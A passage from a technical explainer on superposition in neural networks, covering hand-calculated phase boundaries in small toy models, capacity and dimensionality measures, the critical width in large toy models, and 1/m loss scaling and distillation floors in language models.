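| No two columns are strongly related | Off-diagonal entries of P are of order 1/√N; the largest is about 0.08 for a Gaussian matrix | Opposite pairs, which give −0.5; small blocks |
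| The positions of the nonzero entries are unrelated to W | Features are active independently of one another, or at least in no pattern that follows the columns | Features that tend to be active together and have similar directions |
| For nonnegative vectors, the column signs have no special pattern | Flipping random columns of W leaves the success rate unchanged | Cyclic polytopes |

The largest off-diagonal entries of P are the ones to look at. The average size of all the off-diagonal entries is no test, because P is a projection and its diagonal already determines the sum of squares in each row.

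## Why does a small toy model switch abruptly from dedicated to shared dimensions?

A toy model with two features and one hidden dimension has only a few good arrangements of its weights. As the data become sparser, the average loss of each arrangement changes smoothly, but at some density a different arrangement becomes the best. The best weights jump at that density because the two arrangements have very different weights.

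### Two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues gave the first feature an importance of 1, then varied the importance I of the second, "extra" feature from 0.1 to 10 and the density p of both features from 1 down to 0.01. At each combination they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. The resulting diagram has three regions. In two of them, where the data is dense, the more important feature has a dedicated dimension and the network drops the other. In the third, where the data is sparse, the two features share the dimension as an antipodal pair, with exactly opposite directions.

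Elhage and colleagues compared this diagram with a theoretical one. To make the theoretical diagram, they considered only the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), and chose whichever gave the lowest loss. This calculation is short enough to do by hand.

Suppose that I is at most 1, so the extra feature is the one to drop. With weights (1, 0), the network reproduces the first feature exactly and outputs a constant for the extra one, which it sets through the bias. The best constant is the feature's mean, p/2, and the average squared error is then its variance. A number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a mean square of 1/3, so

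$$L_{\text{drop}}=I\left(\frac p3-\frac{p^2}4\right)$$

With weights (1, −1) and no biases, the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are correct if at most one feature is active. If both are active, the network returns the difference for the larger one and zero for the smaller one, so each error equals the smaller of the two values. The mean square of the smaller of two such random numbers is 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so

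$$L_{\text{share}}=\frac{p^2(1+I)}6$$

The two losses are equal at

$$p=\frac{4I}{2+5I}$$

and sharing is better at any lower density. If I is greater than 1, the features swap roles and the formula becomes p = 4/(5 + 2I).

| Importance of the extra feature | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density below which sharing is better | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

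On sufficiently sparse data, sharing a dimension always gives a lower loss than dropping a feature, because the loss from sharing falls as p² while the loss from dropping falls only as p. As sparsity increases, sharing becomes better soonest when the features are equally important. If one feature matters much less, dropping it adds little loss, while sharing still causes errors in the important one.

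The tutorial *Even Smaller Models of Superposition* trains this network with equal importances. At p = 0.2, at least one of the two features is zero in 96% of inputs, and training produces weights of opposite sign, such as (1, −1). At p = 1, training produces a solution like that of a network without the ReLU.

### Why crossing losses make a jump

At I = 0.5, the two losses cross at p = 4/9, where both are 0.049. Just below that density the lowest loss rises with p at a rate of 0.22, and just above it at a rate of 0.06. The lowest loss is therefore continuous but has a corner, where the best weight for the extra feature jumps from −1 to 0. Physicists call a change with such a corner first-order. In melting, for example, the phase with the lower free energy changes from ice to water at 0 °C.

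Unlike the recovery boundary, this jump does not require a large N. The loss is an average over all possible inputs, so it has no random variation for a large N to remove.

### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues repeated the experiment with three features, two of them of importance 1, and two hidden dimensions. They compared four arrangements, whose losses follow from the calculation above:

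| Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|
| Drop the extra feature | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| Drop one of the other two | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Pair the extra feature with one of the others | p²(1 + I)/6 |
| Pair the other two and give the extra feature its own dimension | p²/3 |

If I is below 1, the choice is between the first and third rows, so the boundary is the same as before. If I is above 1, the choice is between the second and fourth rows. The extra feature then has a dedicated dimension at every density, while the other two switch at p = 4/7 for any such I.

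Elhage and colleagues left out a fifth arrangement, the triangle, in which the three directions are 120° apart. With equal importances, unit weights and no biases, its loss is p²(3 + p)/8. This is higher at every density than the loss of a pair plus a dedicated dimension, p²/3, so leaving out the triangle doesn't change which arrangement has the lowest loss in this simplified comparison.

### Letting the weights vary

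Real networks can use any weights, not just 0 and ±1. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact expected loss as a function of both weights for two features and one dimension, without biases. Many of the minima resemble the three simple solutions, but their exact weights differ. In part of the diagram, the weights at the minimum change smoothly as the density changes. McGrath uses this to explain why the trained diagram looks blurry around its triple point, where the three regions meet (I = 1 and p = 4/7 in the hand calculation).

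McGrath also found a new phase on dense data when both features are important, and called it the "confused feature" regime. Both weights are about 1/√2 and have the same sign, so the network outputs the average of the two features for each of them. At equal importance, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as when the network drops a feature and uses a bias. Without a bias, the network outputs zero for the dropped feature and the loss is p/3, so averaging is better.

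The change from the antipodal pair to confused features appears discontinuous. For equal importances, the best squared weight for the antipodal pair is (8 − 5p)/(8 − 6p). With this correction, the losses cross at p ≈ 0.582 instead of 0.571, and the weights jump there from about (1.06, −1.06) to (0.71, 0.71).

With biases, two equally important features should share the dimension at every density p below 1. If the weights are (1, −1)/√2 and both biases are p/2, the loss without the ReLU would be p/3 − p²/4, the same as for dropping a feature. But some outputs are negative whenever p is below 1, and the ReLU raises them to zero, which brings them closer to the true values, so sharing gives a lower loss. The sharp meeting point at 4/7 comes from assuming that a shared feature has a weight of full size.

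The jump still occurs when the importances are very different. At I = 0.1 and p = 0.16, where the hand calculation puts the crossing, giving the dropped feature a small weight −c reduces its own contribution to the loss by about 0.0047c², but raises the first feature's contribution by at least 0.0078c², even with the best adjustment of the other parameters. The weights have to jump because a small step towards sharing increases the loss, while a large step does not.

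Two such minima can exist at once, and training may stop in the worse one. McGrath found that near a transition, training can reach the best minimum from far fewer starting points than a worse one. Shi and colleagues point out that the trained diagrams show the solutions training reached, which may not be optimal. Averaging nine models can also produce an intermediate value even when each model is clearly on one side of the transition.

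### Fractions of a dimension

With many equally important features, there are many more ways to share. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with N = 400 and m = 30 at a range of densities. A represented feature has a direction of length about 1 and a dropped one has length about 0, so the sum of the squared lengths roughly counts the represented features. They plotted

$$D^*=\frac{m}{\sum_i\|W_i\|^2}$$

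which is the number of dimensions per represented feature. As the data became sparser, D* fell, but it stayed near 1 over one range of densities and near 1/2 over another. On the second plateau the features form antipodal pairs, two to a dimension.

On dense data with equal features, any W whose rows are orthogonal and of length 1 has the same loss as keeping 30 features and dropping 370, apart from small effects of the ReLU. Any such W also gives D* = 1, so the plateau at 1 does not imply that 30 features have dedicated dimensions. Elhage and colleagues note that individual features on this plateau do not cluster at one full dimension each, because the network can use arbitrary directions.

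They also measure what fraction of a dimension a single feature occupies. This is its dimensionality, which can be written as

$$D_i=\frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j(W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

The denominator is the sum of the squared overlaps of W_i with every feature direction, including W_i itself. A feature with a dedicated dimension has D_i = 1, and a member of an antipodal pair has D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a pentagon of unit vectors, the squared overlaps add up to 2.5, so D_i = 2/5.

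In the trained models, many of these values cluster at particular fractions:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The network divides its 30 dimensions into small orthogonal subspaces, and the features in each subspace form a polygon or polyhedron. Features in different subspaces do not interfere. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle and an antipodal pair at right angles to it. Each feature in the triangle then has a dimensionality of 2/3 and each feature in the pair has 1/2, instead of 3/5 for all five.

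Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of arranging electrons on a sphere to minimise their electrical energy. The two problems are similar because, when only one feature is active, the loss from interference is a sum over pairs of feature directions. In that case, the ReLU removes all negative interference, so features in opposite directions do not interfere with each other. This helps explain why antipodal pairs are the best arrangement over such a wide range of densities.

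The dimensionalities add up to about m when the features are packed efficiently. Fred Zhang of UC Berkeley explained this in another comment by comparing D_i with the leverage score, a standard quantity in numerical linear algebra. The leverage scores are the diagonal entries of the projection P from the previous section, and they add up to the rank of W, which is at most m. D_i is never larger than the leverage score of feature i, so the dimensionalities cannot add up to more than m. Their sum reaches m if, for example, the feature directions are spread evenly through the space.

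*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats the experiment with m = 20, equal importances and N = 20, 40, 80 or 160. It counts a feature as dedicated if D_i is above 0.9 and as shared if D_i is between 0.1 and 0.9. With more features per dimension, sharing starts to dominate at lower sparsity. Intermediate values of D_i should be interpreted with some caution at the dense end, because arbitrary directions also produce them.

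With N = m = 20, every feature can have its own dimension, so none should share. But in the same study's first runs, about 8% of features counted as shared at p = 0.05, and about 82% at p = 0.01, because the models had too little training. When p is 0.01, each feature is active in only one input out of a hundred, so training has few chances to improve its weights.

### From a pentagon to two pairs

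The arrangement of feature directions can also change gradually before it switches abruptly. Elhage and colleagues trained five features of equal importance in two dimensions at p = 0.05, which gives a regular pentagon. They then varied how often one feature was active. The other four directions moved away from it when it was active more often and towards it when it was active less often. Once it was rare enough, its direction shrank to zero and the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs.

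Repeated fits showed directly that this change is first-order. Each model was fitted several times because gradient descent works poorly in two dimensions and often stops at a suboptimal solution. Plotting the suboptimal solutions as well revealed the loss curves of both shapes on either side of the crossing.

Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so an active feature causes some positive interference in its neighbours, even when nothing else is active. A negative bias removes part of this interference, and slightly longer feature directions make up for the signal that the bias takes away. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) derives exact losses for inputs with only one active feature. These values imply that the remaining errors of all five features together add about 24% as much loss as dropping one of them.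 A pentagon is therefore better than two pairs and a dropped feature if all five features are equal and very sparse. If one feature becomes much rarer than the rest, dropping it adds less loss and the comparison reverses.

### Capacity as a budget

The plateaus suggest treating dimensions as a limited resource divided among the features. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea. It defines a feature's capacity C_i by a formula equivalent to the dimensionality above. Each capacity lies between 0 and 1, and their sum cannot exceed m.

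When the loss is at its minimum, moving capacity from one feature to another cannot reduce it. A little more capacity must therefore reduce the loss at the same rate for every feature with fractional capacity. A feature gets no capacity if adding some would reduce the loss more slowly than this common rate, even starting from zero. If the rate for a feature is still higher than the common rate at full capacity, that feature has a dedicated dimension. This explains why many features have a capacity of exactly 0 or 1.

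Whether features share dimensions depends on how much a feature's gain from extra capacity changes as it gets more. If returns diminish, the best allocation spreads capacity over several features, whereas if they increase, it gives each feature either a dimension of its own or none.

Scherlis and colleagues calculate the gain for a different toy model, which has to compute a weighted sum of squares, ∑v_i x_i², with fewer squaring neurons than there are features. The features have mean 0 and variance 1. If K is the mean of x_i⁴, the loss is

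$$(K-1)\sum_i\bigl(\|W_i\|^2-v_i\bigr)^2+2\sum_{i\ne j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

The first sum measures errors in the weight given to each feature, and the second is interference. Sparse data have a large K, which makes interference relatively less important. After optimising the length of W_i, the gain from extra capacity is

$$2\left(\frac{(K-1)\,v_i}{(K-3)\,C_i+2}\right)^2$$

This falls as C_i grows if K is above 3, and rises if K is below 3. For features that are zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise spread evenly around zero, K = 1.8/p, so sharing begins at p = 0.6. This is close to the 4/7 from the earlier calculation, but the agreement may be a coincidence because the two models do different tasks.

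With two features and one neuron, their solution gives the capacity of a feature as its weight v varies, while the other feature's weight stays at 1. At p = 0.2, where K = 9, it takes these values:

| v | 0.25 or less | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1 |

If K is above 3, the feature moves gradually from no representation, through sharing, to a dedicated neuron, but if K is 3 or less, its capacity jumps from 0 to 1 as v passes 1. The diagram therefore has a line of first-order changes that ends at a critical point, K = 3 and v = 1, where every way of dividing the full capacity gives the same loss. Scherlis and colleagues compare this to physical systems in which a line of first-order transitions ends at a second-order one, but they leave open whether the analogy extends to quantities such as critical exponents.

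Sharing therefore need not begin abruptly, even in a small model. Shi and colleagues add that the threshold in K depends on the training objective and on what is assumed about the features' mean, so it may not apply to another toy model.

### Different activation functions

Kshitij Sachan, a co-author of the capacity paper, first reported in a comment on Elhage and colleagues' work that the phase diagrams "look quite different depending on the activation function". Scherlis and colleagues then mapped both toy models with a squaring function, a ReLU and a GeLU (a smoothed ReLU), using six features in three dimensions and six in five.

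Their own model gave a similar diagram in every case, with a feature's capacity jumping from 0 to 1 on fairly dense data and a smoother region of sharing on sparse data. The diagram for the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues instead has a large region where capacity stays close to 1/2, presumably because the features form antipodal pairs. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could still share its dimension when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others, but this did not happen with six features in five dimensions.

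Whether the switch is gradual or abrupt depends on how the features divide the space. Scherlis and colleagues prove that any W that uses its full capacity splits the features into blocks, with features in different blocks orthogonal to each other. Within a block, a feature's capacity is proportional to the squared length of its direction, and the capacities add up to the block's dimension. In the sum-of-squares model, all the features that share dimensions form one large block, so their capacities can change gradually. In the autoencoder, they form many small blocks. Small blocks restrict the capacities, but the network can scale each block independently, which seems to suit the task of reconstructing the input. The optimum can then change only by rearranging the blocks, which makes the capacities jump.

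*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) studies an autoencoder without biases that replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, and uses inputs that are symmetric around zero. Features can still overlap in this model, so sharing does not require a ReLU. But these small models give little evidence of a universality like that of sparse recovery, because the position of the boundary, and even whether there is a jump, depends on the activation function, the importances and the task. Guo and colleagues describe a continuous transition in large models with equal features, which the next section discusses.

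### Jumps during training and with more data

Toy models also change abruptly during training, even at a fixed density. Elhage and colleagues followed a model whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs. During training, individual features jumped from one dimensionality to another, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same moments. The researchers suspect that smooth loss curves in larger models consist of many such small jumps.

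Chen and colleagues studied these jumps with six features in two dimensions, using inputs with exactly one active feature. They proved that various regular polygons are critical points of the loss, meaning points where its slope is zero in every direction. They then asked how the preferred polygon depends on the number of training examples, T. In Bayesian statistics, the data assign a probability to every choice of weights. According to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that applies to neural networks, the most probable region is roughly the one with the smallest value of

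$$T\,L+\lambda\ln T+\text{constant}$$

Here L is the loss at the best point of the region, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. For the critical points below, λ is half the number of independent directions in which a small parameter change affects the loss. The network has 18 parameters (12 weights and 6 biases). At the hexagon, only a rotation of the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged, so λ = 17/2. At the pentagon, the dropped feature's two weights and its bias can also vary without changing the loss, so λ = 14/2.

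| Arrangement | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, dropped feature has a negative bias | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon, dropped feature has a positive bias | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

With few examples, the simpler pentagon is more probable. The hexagon's advantage in loss grows in proportion to the number of examples, T, while its complexity penalty grows only as ln T, so the hexagon eventually becomes more probable, at a predicted size of about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues tested this prediction by drawing weights at random from the Bayesian distribution for ten datasets at each size, and found the switch between 600 and 700.

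Ordinary training did not make the same switch. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the known critical points and dropped abruptly between them. Some runs passed from a square with two dropped features to a pentagon, but none went from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the hexagon has a lower loss. The two shapes may be too far apart, or a region of high loss may separate them, so each training step has only a tiny chance of moving from one to the other.

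They propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever training jumps from one arrangement to another, the Bayesian distribution also switches between the same two at some number of examples. A switch in the Bayesian distribution need not have a matching jump in training. Their analysis supported the hypothesis for most of the jumps they observed and was inconclusive for two. A follow-up, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025), tests whether the rate of such jumps follows a law like the Arrhenius equation in chemistry, in which reactions become exponentially rarer as the energy barrier rises. Some of its experiments recovered known scaling laws, while others deviated from the theory.

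None of these jumps corresponds to crossing the Donoho–Tanner curve. Chen and colleagues kept N = 6, m = 2 and k = 1 throughout, so every network they trained is at the same point of the recovery diagram, δ = 1/3 and ρ = 1/2.

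## What transition appears in large toy models?

As its hidden layer gets wider, a toy model with thousands of equally important features goes from representing some of them to representing all of them. Guo and colleagues found this by training networks with N = 10,000 features at many widths m. The fraction of represented features rises continuously with m, rather than jumping as it does in small models, and reaches 1 at a critical width m*. Features share dimensions both below and above m*.

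### Ten thousand equal features

In the main experiment, each feature is active with probability p = 0.005, independently of the others, so an input has k = 50 active features on average. An active feature takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The earlier toy models used values between 0 and 1, but doubling every value only multiplies the loss by four. Training starts from random feature directions of length 1 and runs for 30,000 steps, with newly drawn inputs at every step.

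In a narrow network, the trained feature directions fall into two groups. The directions in one group have nearly equal lengths of order 1, while those in the other have lengths close to zero. The biases split in the same way. Nothing in the data distinguishes one feature from another, so which directions shrink must be random. In a wide network, all the feature directions have about the same length.

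To count the represented features, Guo and colleagues use the participation ratio

$$r=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i\|W_i\|^2\bigr)^2}{\sum_i\|W_i\|^4}$$

If some of the directions have the same length and the rest are zero, r is the number of nonzero directions. The fraction r/N is the order parameter, the physicists' term for a quantity that shows which phase a system is in. It stays below 1 for m < m* and reaches 1 without a jump. The loss falls slowly with m below the critical width and roughly as 1/m above it.

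The paper does not give a precise value of m*. For 50 active features, its plots of the average length and bias in the full-representation phase start at m = 350, so the transition lies at or somewhat below that width.

The transition is sharp only in the limit where k and m are large and N is much larger than either. By analogy with physics, results should vary more from run to run near a continuous transition. In ten repeated runs, however, the variation of r/N increased only mildly below the transition, and the variation of the loss did not peak.

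The bend in the loss curve is weak evidence of a transition by itself. Guo and colleagues also trained a variant in which all feature directions must have the same length, so the network can't drop some features and keep others. This variant has no transition, but its loss curve bends in a similar way. The evidence for two phases comes from the lengths of the feature directions.

### Dedicated dimensions are never the best choice

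At every width in the main experiment, the model represented more than m features, so partial representation is already a form of superposition. Guo and colleagues prove that this must be the case, at least for sparse, independent and equally important features.

Suppose a network gives each of m features its own dimension and drops the rest. If it then represents one dropped feature in the direction exactly opposite to that of a represented one, this removes the loss from dropping that feature, which is the feature's variance, 4p/3 − p². As in the two-feature model, the new pair causes errors only when both features are active, which adds a loss of 4p²/3.

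The change lowers the total loss whenever p is below 4/7, the same boundary that the hand calculation gives for two equal features in one dimension. At p = 0.005, it removes about 200 times as much loss as it adds. So an arrangement with only dedicated dimensions and dropped features is never optimal for such data, although the argument doesn't show which arrangement is best. The argument could also fail for features that are usually active together, because their errors would then be common.

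The boundary in large models therefore differs from the one in the two-feature diagram. The small model switches between dedicated and shared dimensions at a density more than a hundred times higher than the density in this experiment. At p = 0.005, sharing is always worthwhile, and only the number of features that share remains to be determined.

### How much interference must there be?

The paper's theory approximates the trained network by a simpler one, in which r features are represented by directions of the same length, with the same bias, and the other N − r are dropped and have no direction. Each dropped feature adds its variance to the loss, whatever the width, while the amount a represented feature adds depends on interference.

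Consider r directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with r larger than m. Their r × r matrix of inner products has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to r. The sum of the squared inner products equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so it is smallest when all m eigenvalues are equal, and is then r²/m. Leaving out the inner product of each direction with itself and averaging over the remaining r(r − 1) gives a form of the Welch bound:

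$$\text{mean squared overlap}\;\ge\;\frac{r-m}{m(r-1)}$$

The three colour directions meet this bound exactly. For r = 3 and m = 2, the bound is 1/4, and the inner product of each pair is −1/2, which squares to 1/4. When r is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/m, which is also the average squared inner product between random directions.

The interference on a readout is a sum of contributions from dozens of active features. Guo and colleagues therefore treat it as Gaussian, with mean zero and the smallest variance that the bound allows. If the network represents every feature and m is much smaller than N, this variance is

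$$\sigma^2\approx\frac{4k}{3m}$$

where 4/3 is the mean square of an active value. With k = 50 and m = 500, σ is about 0.37, compared with an average active value of 1.

When a feature is inactive, a negative bias keeps most of the interference from getting through the ReLU. If the bias is −βσ, the mean squared error that still gets through is σ²g(β), where g is the function in the formula for the recovery curves. The bias also lowers the readout of an active feature. Lengthening the feature direction slightly compensates for this at a typical active value, but weaker values still come out too low and stronger ones too high. For weak interference, the loss per represented feature works out as

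$$\sigma^2\,\min_\beta\Bigl[g(\beta)+p\Bigl(1+\frac{\beta^2}{4}\Bigr)\Bigr]$$

When p is very small, the best β is close to √(2 ln(1/p)) and the term pβ²/4 dominates. This gives the formula for the loss in the full-representation phase:

$$L\approx\frac{2k^2}{3Nm}\ln\frac Nk$$

At p = 0.005, the bracket has a minimum of 0.0139, and the simplified formula uses 0.0132, so the last step loses little accuracy. The Gaussian assumption makes the predicted loss slightly too high, because training makes large positive interference rarer than in a normal distribution.

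### The critical width

Representing a feature has two costs: the errors in its own readout, and the interference it adds to every other readout. Let f = r/N be the fraction of features represented. Since dropped features cause no interference, the error per represented feature is proportional to f, and the total error of the represented features to f². Relative to the loss from dropping everything, which is about 4k/(3N), the total loss is

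$$1-f+f^2\,\frac{m^*}{2m},\qquad m^*=k\ln\frac Nk$$

The best fraction is f = m/m* for widths below m*, and f = 1 above. For N = 10,000 and k = 50, m* is 265, and the formula gives these values:

| m | Fraction represented | Features per dimension | Loss, relative to dropping everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 38 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 38 | 0.62 |
| 265 | 1 | 38 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 1 | 20 | 0.26 |
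| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.13 |

At m = 132, representing every feature gives the same loss as dropping every feature. Full representation begins only at twice that width, because representing the last feature also adds interference to all the others. At m = 200, for instance, representing every feature would give a relative loss of 0.66, but dropping a quarter of them reduces it to 0.62.

In this approximation, the loss and its slope are continuous at m*, and only the curvature jumps. In the small models, the slope itself jumps where the loss curves of two arrangements cross.

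Well below the transition at m*, the loss grows in proportion to the number of active features, because most of it comes from features the network has dropped, while well above m* it grows approximately as the square of that number. Trained networks followed both patterns.

Guo and colleagues also varied the number of active features at N = 10,000. When they divided the widths by k ln(N/k), the critical points lined up, which supports the predicted growth of m*. The k log(N/k) rule for sparse recovery has the same growth, but the two boundaries could still differ.

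The constant in front is less certain. For active values with mean v̄ and variance s², the limiting formula is

$$m^*=\frac{4s^2}{\bar v^2+s^2}\,k\ln\frac Nk$$

The factor equals 1 for values spread evenly between 0 and 2. The formula predicts a smaller critical width when active values vary less, but in experiments with 16 active features the critical width became larger. Solving the Gaussian approximation numerically, without taking the limit, gives the right trend. The limiting formula also predicts a constant number of features per dimension throughout the partial phase, whereas in trained networks this number peaked near the transition. The value of 265 is therefore an estimate, and it agrees with the plots only in that it lies below 350.

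### Unequal firing rates

Real features differ in how often they are active. Guo and colleagues modelled this by making the probability that the i-th most common feature is active proportional to 1/i^ε, while keeping the average number of active features fixed. With N = 10,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.2, the probabilities range from about 0.5% to 0.08%.

When features fire at different rates, the network represents common features first as the width increases. Representing rare features reduces the loss only a little, so they come last. The critical width is therefore larger than when all features fire equally often, but the loss is lower. Common features take up a larger share of the hidden space, as measured by their leverage scores, and receive less interference, so they need a less negative bias and a shorter direction. A calculation for small differences in firing rates correctly predicts the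 sign of all these changes but overestimates their size.

The transition disappears when features occur at strongly unequal rates. At ε = 2, the lengths of the feature directions vary continuously from common to rare features, even in narrow networks, so there are no separate groups to count. The transition is well defined only up to an ε of about 1. Word frequencies in natural language have an exponent close to 1, so if features in language models are distributed like words, they are near the edge of this range.

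Variation in the number of active features from one input to the next has a smaller effect on the critical width. With an average of 20 active features, more variation increased the critical width, because inputs with many active features have the most interference.

### Two other accounts of large models

Two earlier theories of the toy model also lead to a loss proportional to 1/m. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) studied equally important features and let the network use separate matrices for compressing and rebuilding. They noticed that large trained networks treat all features statistically alike. In one network with 512 features, each feature's own value was multiplied by 1.29, give or take 0.01, in its readout. The biases were equally uniform, and the individual interference weights looked like noise.

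To test whether the details of those weights matter, they built a matrix by hand, combining m rows of a Hadamard matrix into a projection with equal diagonal entries. Its pattern resembles a Persian rug and looks nothing like trained weights, but it has the smallest possible interference variance. After they tuned one scale and one bias, its loss matched that of trained networks.

Cowsik and colleagues' theory gives a loss per feature of order p when m is much smaller than k, and of order p²N/m, up to logarithms, when m is much larger than k. The later paper has the same two regimes, but Cowsik and colleagues assume that every feature has a direction. In their smallest networks, with 128 features, the diagonal weights were far from uniform when both p and m/N were small. They attribute this to the networks' size and report that it fades as N grows, but Guo and colleagues found a clear split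 at N = 10,000. The studies differ in their weights and training procedures, and neither explains the disagreement. The rug shows that full representation can match trained networks over much of the diagram, but it doesn't rule out a partial phase at small widths.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, instead controlled the number of represented features directly. Their optimiser either shrinks every feature vector slightly at each step (weight decay) or pulls its length towards 1. Strong weight decay leaves roughly m features represented, which they call weak superposition, while pulling lengths towards 1 keeps every feature represented, which they call strong superposition. With N = 10,240 and an average of one active feature, they trained networks with widths from 8 to 1,024 on three distributions of feature frequency.

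Under strong superposition, the loss fell as a power of m, with exponents of 1.01 ± 0.05, 1.0 ± 0.1 and 0.89 ± 0.05 for the three distributions. This is again because squared overlaps scale as 1/m. Under weak superposition, nearly all the loss came from missing features, so the loss depended on how many active features were missing. If the i-th feature's frequency is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, dropping all but the first m features gives a loss proportional to 1/m^(α−1). Under strong superposition, the exponent was 1 until α reached about 1.5, then rose as 2(α − 1).

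Strong superposition corresponds to full representation, but weak superposition differs from partial representation. In the partial phase, a network without weight decay still represents many more features than it has dimensions. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, weight decay produces the near-dedicated arrangement of weak superposition by penalising long feature directions. The resulting networks have higher losses than strongly superposed networks of the same width.

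The two papers also report different effects of sparsity. Liu and colleagues found that the loss grows in proportion to the average number of active features, while the later paper found nearly quadratic growth in the full phase. Liu and colleagues tested between 1 and about 7.5 active features, too few to apply the large-k theory with confidence.

### Does loss fall as 1/m in language models?

Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, as the features. Each feature's direction is then a row of the final matrix, which turns the hidden state into a score for each token. The models had more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, but none of the directions had vanished.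 The mean squared overlap between directions fell roughly as 1/m, although the data were too noisy for a fit.

They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

$$L=\frac{C}{m^{a}}+L_0$$

with the same C and a for all models, but a separate L₀ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study how loss depends on size and data, published results imply an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

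Token frequencies have an exponent near 1, so a model that dropped the rarest tokens should improve much more slowly with width than observed. This favours strong superposition, if tokens are the right features. But deeper models also tend to be wider, so a fit that uses only the width m counts the benefit of extra layers as a benefit of width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the contributions of width and depth may scale similarly. Shi and colleagues add that measurements of the final matrix do not show what determines the loss in the rest of the network.

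To separate the two contributions, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that the loss is the sum of four terms. Three are inversely proportional to the width m, the number of layers, and the cube root of the amount of training, respectively, and the fourth is a constant. The formula describes the Pythia and Chinchilla losses well, but the main fits fix the exponents in advance, so they show that 1/m is compatible with the data but don't measure the width exponent. For Pythia, three coefficients had to be fitted to the estimated final losses of only six models, and Liu and Gore call that evidence less conclusive. The Chinchilla data cover more combinations of width and depth and give better support.

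Liu and colleagues also discuss the more common explanation of such scaling laws, in which the exponents come from power laws in the data. If models learn common patterns first and rare ones later, the loss can fall as a power of model size without any interference. Even an exponent of exactly 1 would not show that superposition is the cause, because another toy model they cite produces the same exponent by averaging over independent, noisy parts.

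None of this work shows a language model crossing from partial to full representation. At most, the 1/m scaling suggests that the models are in the full-representation regime.

### A loss floor in distillation

The nearest thing to a test of the critical width in a language model comes from distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Students often stop improving before they match the teacher. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) proposes that this happens because the student's hidden layer is too narrow to represent all of the teacher's features, so the most important ones take priority.

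They estimated the teacher's features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent a layer's activity as a sparse combination of many directions. In the middle layer of Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, they counted 28,665 features, of which an average of 218 were active at a time. Their formula for the critical width, Np ln(1/p), equals k ln(N/k). It gives 1,065 for this layer, and 1,147 and 1,186 for two others.

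Sarkar and Deka then trained students of five widths, all with 24 layers like the teacher. The table shows the students' remaining distance from the teacher, in nats per token, next to two fits calculated from the published coefficients. The first fit adds a constant to the loss predicted from dropped features, and the second is a smooth power law.

| Student width | Features kept, predicted | Measured floor | Dropped features plus a constant | Power law |
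|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 1.320 | 1.336 | 1.32 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 1.008 | 0.982 | 0.99 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 0.733 | 0.723 | 0.75 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 0.652 | 0.637 | 0.64 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 0.586 | 0.624 | 0.58 |

The floor falls as the student gets wider, as predicted. Both fits describe it well, with R² values of 0.993 and 0.998, but five points are too few to choose between them, and the power law has one more adjustable parameter. Between widths of 768 and 1,024, the dropped-feature formula predicts almost no improvement, but the measured floor still fell by 0.066.

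No student was wider than 1,065, so the experiment could not have shown a change at the critical width. The widest student has the same architecture as the teacher, so some setting of its weights reproduces the teacher exactly, with a distance of zero. Its floor of 0.586 must therefore come from limited training rather than from its width or architecture. The students trained on about 490 million tokens, less than 0.2% of the teacher's training tokens. Limited training may also explain part of the floor in the narrower students, and training the narrowest one for a third longer lowered its floor by 2.8%.

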